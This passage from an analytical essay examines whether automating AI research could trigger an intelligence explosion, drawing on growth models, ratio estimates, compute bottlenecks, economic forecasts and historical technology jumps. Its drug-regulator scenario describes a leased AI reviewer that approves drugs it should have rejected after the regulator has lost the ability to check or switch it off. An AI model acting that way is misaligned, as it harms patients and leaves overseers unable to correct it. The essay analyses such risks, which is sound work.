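For example, if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to *S* to the power 0.1. Ten doublings multiply *S* by 1,024 and the growth rate by 2 to the power 10 × 0.1, which is 2. If *a* is 0.4 instead, the exponent is −0.1 and the growth rate halves over the same ten doublings.

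These two cases are closer than the words "explosion" and "slowdown" suggest. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 3.7 years in the accelerating case and about 7 years in the slowing one. The accelerating case mathematically reaches infinity, but only after about seven and a half years. A take-off can therefore last years even with a ratio slightly above 1, which would give a legislature time to pass several laws.

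The speed at the start can matter more than the ratio. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If *R* suddenly rises a hundredfold, the growth rate jumps to 6.3 times its old level, even with *a* at 0.4. With *b* at 0.5, progress then slows, but it stays above its old pace until software is 100 million times better, if that much improvement is possible. Institutions could therefore face a long period of rapid change without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

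### Estimates of the ratio

*a* and *b* are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio from history. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then *R*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ must have stayed constant, so *a* times the growth rate of *R* must equal *b* times the growth rate of *S*. The ratio *a*/*b* is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

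Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, made this comparison for several areas of computing. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. They think the first systems that can fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, without extra computing power.

Tadepalli (2026) adds a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compares it with earlier ones. Davidson and Houlden made one of the earlier estimates for Forethought. Erdil and colleagues, and later Ho and Whitfill, made the others in work connected with the research institute Epoch AI.

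| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *a*/*b* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (Forethought) | several areas | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (Epoch AI) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (Epoch AI) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (Epoch AI) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
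| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The results also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 1.24 times, for a ratio of 1.07. This leaves out the chips that laboratories have also been buying. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, and cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.72 doublings. Counting staff and chips equally would be reasonable, and it would lower Tadepalli's ratio to about 0.9, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion.

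Tadepalli also objects that the standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

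An intelligence explosion requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so the total amount of research hardly grows. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, and from how research work is divided between short and long tasks. The central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

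Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The results depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. Laboratories could narrow the gap by publishing better data, and governments that want early warning of an explosion could ask them to do so.

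Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure AI's ability. In their model, progress sustains itself if a one-point rise on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from how much engineers say AI helps them, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger. The ratio could still be above 1, because it describes what would happen once AI did most of the research, and people still do much of it.

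Critics often point to diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports, for example, that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever *b* is above 0, while an explosion is impossible in the standard model only if *b* is at least as large as *a*.

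Experts disagree about whether automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". On 27 September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam expressed scepticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing among other things that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process. The next day, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that automated AI research could set off an explosion and were urging governments to act.

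### Bottlenecks in research

AI is likely to be better at some parts of AI research than at others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing power needed for one of them, training would still need half as much as before. Anyone measuring progress during the spurt might expect it to continue, but progress would stall until AI could improve the other process too.

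People may also remain a bottleneck. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that someone can specify clearly, leaving people the essential work in between that is hard to define. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the process. He thinks regulators should focus on the point when a company tries to remove people from it altogether, since that is easier to identify than superintelligence.

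The most common technical objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but enough chips for only ten experiments a week, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

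In the standard model, this would mean *R* stopped rising with *S*. If *R* stayed fixed and *b* were 0.5, the growth rate after ten doublings would be 1/32 of its starting value. An explosion therefore requires extra thinking to make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, the two were strong complements, and extra thinking was of little use without extra chips. They had limited data on computing power and wages, and could not tell which version was right.

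Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement halves each time *S* doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments, and *R* rises with *S* after all. They also argue that training each new generation, which can take months, would get faster. Their reply works only if small experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some gains may therefore show up only in large tests, which would weaken Eth and Davidson's reply.

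Laboratories can also buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already operating within AI companies, but it is slower than a loop that runs entirely in software, because factories and power stations take time to build. If computing power is the limit, take-off will probably last years, and governments will be able to see much of it from outside.

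### Whether skill at AI research carries over

An AI system could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with AI research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". AI needs only the narrow abilities to keep improving itself, so this loop could accelerate for years while broad abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

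Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that companies do not have the data to let them practise most things. Programming is unusual because the internet holds a vast amount of actual code. For most other work, such as negotiating with an armed group or closing a funding round, there are only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

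Learning faster from each example would not help if there were no examples. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could simulate the missing experience, because they could not tell whether the simulation was right. On SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the answers that the automatic grader accepted. If that happens with code, which is comparatively easy to check, an AI system that practised politics against a simulated electorate could go badly wrong. Customers and voters often don't know what they want until they have to choose. Reed expects an isolated data centre to produce systems that do very well on tests but disappoint in real use, so superintelligence in most fields would not come until companies were using AI throughout the economy.

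The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, defends the faster view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) and an earlier essay. As Smith reports, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. This is a good reason to expect AI to excel at AI research, but it does not address Reed's argument, which is about fields where nobody can check the answer inside a data centre.

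A different weakness in Reed's argument is that AI companies are not isolated. Genewein and colleagues point out that millions or even billions of people may use a system regularly, and that companies could train on those interactions. Companies may already be accumulating the experience that Reed thinks is missing, at least for work done on computers.

If Reed is right, institutions are in a better position than in a sudden intelligence explosion. They would see AI enter each field before it became superhuman there, and hospitals, armies and companies with valuable records could set conditions for sharing them. But institutions would still be vulnerable in software security, because AI can practise finding flaws entirely on computers. A system that was superhuman at that alone could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

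### Other routes to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also keep scaling up existing methods with more chips and data, find a fundamentally different method, or connect many human-level systems into a group more capable than any of its members. The routes can overlap, and progress on one may help with another.

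By their standard, a superintelligent system should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is more relevant to institutions than Good's comparison with individuals, because institutions rely on such groups to check difficult work.

Scaling could change AI enormously even if AI doesn't improve itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gets about 1.5 times better each year for the same money, that spending on it rises about 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become about three times more efficient. Together, these would multiply effective computing power roughly tenfold each year, or ten billion-fold over a decade. For every AI system running today, that would be enough to run more systems than there are people in the world.

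Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that uses $1 billion of computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could afford to do things with AI that only the richest companies can afford now. This could overload institutions even if the best AI systems never improved.

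Genewein and colleagues also list possible obstacles, including a shortage of data, rising costs, research that keeps getting harder and a deliberate slowdown by governments. They think one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement is what they call the evaluation problem. Self-improvement requires a way to tell whether a change has made a system better, and nobody has a fast, reliable way of scoring general ability above the human level. Without one, self-improvement could stall or even make systems worse. Regulators need something similar, because they cannot judge a superhuman system by comparing its answers with an expert's. A laboratory that solved the problem would therefore have a test that regulators could use, although a test of ability is not enough to show that a system is safe.

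They do not predict which obstacles will matter most. They think self-improvement could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between. They suggest that progress may come as a series of large changes across many fields, rather than one great leap when AI reaches human level. Institutions could then learn from each change before the next, if the gaps were long enough.

### Take-off speed and institutional failure

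Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people who worry about superintelligence often make together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third. Whether institutions would fail is a separate question, because they might survive a rapid transformation or break down during a gradual one.

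A drug regulator can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose a laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in three months, and the new system designs 5,000 promising drugs. If only large factories can make them, and no factory may sell a drug without approval, the regulator can test 50 a year and leave the others waiting. Some patients will die who could have been saved by a drug in the queue. But the regulator has survived a fast take-off, because it still decides which drugs go on sale and can withdraw any that prove harmful.

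Now suppose the system also works out how to make the drugs with cheap equipment, and the instructions leak. Thousands of small workshops start selling untested drugs online. In this case, a fast take-off has led to institutional failure, because the regulator has the same staff and legal powers as before but cannot find most of the sellers.

If the take-off lasts twenty years instead, applications might rise by 10% a year, reaching almost seven times their original number. The regulator hires more reviewers, gives them AI tools and every few years asks the legislature for a bigger budget. It makes mistakes, but corrects them when doctors report them. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

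But over the same twenty years, the regulator might save money by replacing its reviewers with an AI system leased from a company that also designs drugs. In the last year, doctors notice a pattern of deaths and suspect that the system has been approving drugs it should have rejected. By then, nobody at the regulator can review an application without it, and switching it off would stop all approvals of new medicines. The take-off was slow and each step seemed sensible, but the regulator can no longer correct a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar gradual loss of control across a whole society.

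In the two fast cases, the outcome depends on whether the drugs have to pass through the regulator, and in the two slow cases, on whether the regulator keeps people who can check the work. The ratio *a*/*b* doesn't reflect either of these factors.

Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has come to think this may be the wrong way to frame the problem. The regulator that leased its reviewers is a good reason to take him seriously, since people watching only for an explosion would never have noticed anything wrong. But speed still limits an institution's ability to recover. If it takes three years to train a drug reviewer, the regulator could rebuild its staff several times during a twenty-year take-off, but not even once during a three-month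 one.

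## Models of how fast the world would change

Even if a laboratory built a superintelligence in three months, the rest of the world might take much longer to change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI is improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, however quickly the technology improves.

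### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models rises about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of equally capable AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year.

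This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but that could change quickly. If AI did one-hundredth as much research as people, at this rate it would do a quarter as much as people a year later and about six times as much as people the year after that.

Making progress ten times faster would take more than a tenfold increase in research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. If human research effort grew at 4% a year, it would increase about fiftyfold over a century. Fitting the same progress into a decade would require a bigger increase, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at about 600-fold, because there is only a tenth of the time to do the work.

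Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that. It assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and that AI never speeds up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which they estimate would be enough for more than 300 years of progress. So a century of progress in a decade does not require the explosive self-improvement that economists are trying to model.

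It depends on AI being able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades. They recognise that experiments and equipment would hold research back, and allow for this by raising the necessary increase to 10,000-fold. But this assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that hard-to-improve steps in research limit how much AI can add.

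### Why decisions would lag behind

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought even a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a different and much riskier decision.

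If everything else sped up, people would still need as long as before to read a report, argue with colleagues and change their minds, so they would have less time to respond to each development. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed schedules. AI advisers could help leaders understand their choices, but the leaders would still have to decide whether to trust the advice.

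The thought experiment speeds up the use of inventions as well as their discovery. The missile crisis could not have happened until two governments had built large numbers of weapons and one had put some in Cuba. If discovery became ten times faster, production might not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it eventually would, because robots could build factories that made more robots, and industrial output might double every few years or even months.

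### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it would greatly affect how well the future goes. Losing control of AI is one, but many are not directly about AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

Some changes involve new weapons. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth, so a government could build such a force in secret. Other changes involve control of resources. The first country to exploit asteroids and other resources in space could come to dominate the rest without fighting them. Governments may soon negotiate new rules for space. Those rules might still apply when countries become able to exploit these resources, since the last major agreement has lasted almost 60 years.

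Legislatures might also have to decide whether some AI systems deserve rights before anyone knows whether those systems are conscious. Companies have a commercial reason to make AI companions seem to have feelings, and a reason to train AI workers to deny having any. What an AI system says about its own feelings would therefore be poor evidence either way.

People might also ignore good advice from AI once they know it can argue persuasively for anything. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, and they think a century of technological progress would more than double average incomes. They doubt that people can leave all these problems for a superintelligence to solve, because some would arise before it existed.

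The list supports the overload reading, but it gives possibilities without dates or probabilities. Several also require large numbers of rockets, robots or weapons, which would take longer to produce than a design on a computer.

### From invention to adaptation

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into useful products. People and firms decide to use those products during adoption, and firms, social norms and laws change to suit them during adaptation. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the first three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the tool's adoption by many law firms. Adaptation might then include new court rules about who must check AI-written filings.

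The later stages are slow partly because AI often has to learn from real use, where mistakes can do serious damage. As self-driving cars get better, they can drive more, which provides more data to improve them, much as a Go program improves by playing against itself. But this has taken more than two decades, because safety limits how many cars a company can put on the road before it has fixed the last set of problems.

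Organisations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI product that works in one hospital may have to learn again in the next. Privacy rules limit how much organisations can share. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and societies are unlikely to let AI run thousands of them. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity after it became available, because they had to redesign their factories first.

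Chatbots seem to be a counterexample, since 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while chatbots cost little or nothing to try. These figures also don't measure how many hours people spend using each technology.

They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. That is convincing for uses that require long trials or public consent, but less so for office work, because AI might speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a superintelligence could read a firm's records, interview its staff and write new procedures for them.

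The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly estimate the speed of invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly estimate how quickly inventions come into use. The world could make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade and still take several decades to use most of them.

### What a bottleneck does to speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much a slow step matters. If a share *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs

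1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If 90% of the process runs 100 times faster, the whole runs about 9 times faster. If only 50% does, the whole runs about twice as fast. Even infinite speed in the improved part would raise these figures only to 10 and 2. So if more than a tenth of a process cannot go faster, a tenfold speed-up is impossible.

This does not rule out a century of progress in a decade, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are talking about the average across many fields. Suppose there are ten equally important fields and one speeds up 100-fold while the others stay the same. Average progress is then almost 11 times faster. But if the ten are equally long, consecutive steps in developing a single product, speeding up one of them 100-fold makes the whole process only about 1.1 times faster.

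MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest gains in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development. Much of the early pressure on institutions would therefore come from software, which usually needs no official approval before use.

AI companies already have bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human reviewers could not keep up, so the company now also uses AI to check code. It estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Bottlenecks can therefore move or ease, but Anthropic eased this one by relying more on AI to check AI.

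### Drugs and elections

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies similar reasoning to medicine in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or the European Union. If finding the candidate took another four years, an invented figure, and AI cut this to two weeks, the total would fall from about eleven and a half years to seven and a half, so the drug would reach patients only about 1.5 times as fast.

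Amodei thinks reforms could shorten drug testing. Regulators could accept AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic, reducing the need for animal tests, or let companies compare patients with a simulated control group. Better drugs would also need smaller trials because, other things being equal, researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

But small trials miss rare harms. However well a drug works, researchers need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Anthropic also points out that more intelligence cannot reveal a drug's effects over decades of use before those decades have passed. A superintelligence might predict those effects correctly, but regulators would need a reason to trust the prediction.

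The number of drugs is a separate problem from the time each one takes. Thousands could go through a seven-year process at once if there were enough patients, doctors and reviewers. Amodei warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. Jack Clark, another Anthropic executive, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates.

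Elections have a more rigid timetable. Anthropic notes that AI cannot move them earlier than the date a constitution sets. If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of change at today's pace, as if Americans had elected a president in 1984 and not voted again until 2024. Some parliaments can call early elections, and legislatures can act between elections, but voters would still have little time to see a policy's effects before judging it.

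### Economists' models of growth

Standard growth theory provides an argument for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that an economy with twice as many workers and machines would produce more than twice as much, because it would also generate more new ideas. Today, a richer economy can buy more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI could replace workers, the economy could use its extra output to run more AI, which would produce still more output. In monetary terms, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar spent running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

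Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, agree that an explosion is possible but expect "weak links" to delay it. These are essential tasks that machines cannot yet do well, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient through the night. How much these tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite.

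Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula matches the limit in Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes bottlenecks even tighter. The table applies their formula to three cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
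|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

On their preferred assumption, perfect automation of every job that someone could do remotely on a computer would raise output by only about a fifth. But the last row shows how much this result depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy that automated. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but it comes from an economy in which people still do most of the thinking. Some weak links are not human tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources.

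Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues historical patterns, American growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, growth never becomes infinite and eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

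In the historical case, the path that eventually explodes and the one that stalls look almost the same for 75 years, so governments could not tell them apart from growth figures. The estimates also rest on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out how fast firms had automated tasks in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halve the measured rate of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

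Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models how progress in one field helps research in others and how higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The six-year figure therefore depends on assumptions about automation, and the two sides disagree largely about those assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do.

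Estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over the next decade also differ, by a factor of roughly ten. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a total gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points every year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the last weak link will be people checking what AI has done. Even if checking were only 1% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the whole process to 100 times its original speed. Inspections, audits and court hearings are ways of checking, so competition would put pressure on them too.

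### Delayed benefits and fast harms

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when laboratories develop it. They conclude that institutions have many opportunities to intervene and can worry less about how fast AI's abilities grow. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan writes that there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

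This is reassuring only if the institutions at risk are the ones deploying the AI. A hospital gets no benefit from an AI scheduling system until its managers buy it and its staff learn to use it. But criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never adopted any. The hospital's slow adoption would not delay the attack, and could make the damage worse if it left the hospital without AI defences.

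Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to one link can do great harm. An operation needs a surgeon, electricity, anaesthetic and the patient's records. Better records software will not get many more patients through surgery if there are too few surgeons, but an attacker who locks the records can stop every operation.

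Defenders have bottlenecks too. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use, so the hard part of defence became repairing them fast enough. An attacker may need only one serious flaw that defenders have not yet repaired.

Attackers face bottlenecks too. A gang that breaks into a hospital's computers still has to negotiate a ransom and launder the money. If breaking in takes half the gang's time and AI makes that part 100 times faster, the gang can carry out only about twice as many attacks. Police can concentrate on the steps that AI does not speed up, such as laundering money.

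How much time slow diffusion gives institutions therefore depends on who has to adopt the technology. A faulty AI system cannot misread scans across a whole country until many hospitals use it, and a dictator cannot rely on a robot army until factories have built one. Institutions would probably see those dangers coming. But fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks require only a few willing users, so institutions might get very little warning of them.

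Slow growth could also leave governments short of money to respond. In Jones and Tonetti's historical case, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant. A cybersecurity agency with a fairly ordinary budget might therefore have to deal with attackers using very advanced AI. Explosive growth could bring in far more tax revenue, but it would leave the agency less time to hire and train people.

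In the slides, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote diffusion and to improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They do not recommend relying on slow diffusion. Their advice makes sense if defenders need AI as much as attackers do. But it means hospitals and water companies may have to adopt AI defences much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to adopt AI.

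## What past technologies and shocks show

Growth models can estimate how fast the world might change, but they leave out how courts, regulators and legislatures respond when a technology surprises them. History offers some examples, and both sides cite them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the slow spread of electricity, while people who expect a break with the past tend to point to the atomic bomb.

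### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Because five years have passed, the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with an established trend.

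A study of 38 trends found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The earliest of the ten events was the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, and the latest was a superconductor from 1987. The others include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

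That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a jump, and kept those they could find data on. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit.

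The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, yet *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, by many measures, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. Extrapolating a hyperbolic curve for AI could be similarly misleading.

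A large jump in technological performance may matter very little to institutions. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The researchers found no robust jump from the printing press, the cotton gin or penicillin, or in their two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. Smooth progress in AI would therefore be little comfort to a regulator, since some of the inventions that changed society most also arrived without a measurable jump.

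Steady progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, when one did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI could cross similar thresholds. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 8% of such jobs. At 99% it would finish about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. An employer might see a useless tool become reliable within a year or two, even though its error rate had been falling steadily.

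Some of these thresholds are predictable. Grace thinks anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Jumps may also be a sign of more to come. The pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

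### Electricity in factories

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Many owners needed new buildings for the new layout.

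Electricity started fires and killed people, but institutions more or less kept up. American insurers, who paid for the fires, worked with engineers and others on a national electrical code, published in 1897. Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, when most factory machinery still ran on steam or water. Most of the damage was local, and owners could rewire a dangerous building.

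This is a good precedent for the view that institutions will adapt, but in this case they had about forty years to adapt. They might have much less time with a technology that people can use in the buildings they already have.

### Factory law

Industrialisation put more strain on institutions. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in the English Midlands, in 1771. English labour law had developed around small workshops, where local magistrates dealt with complaints. It was poorly suited to mills where hundreds of people, many of them children, worked long shifts beside dangerous machines.

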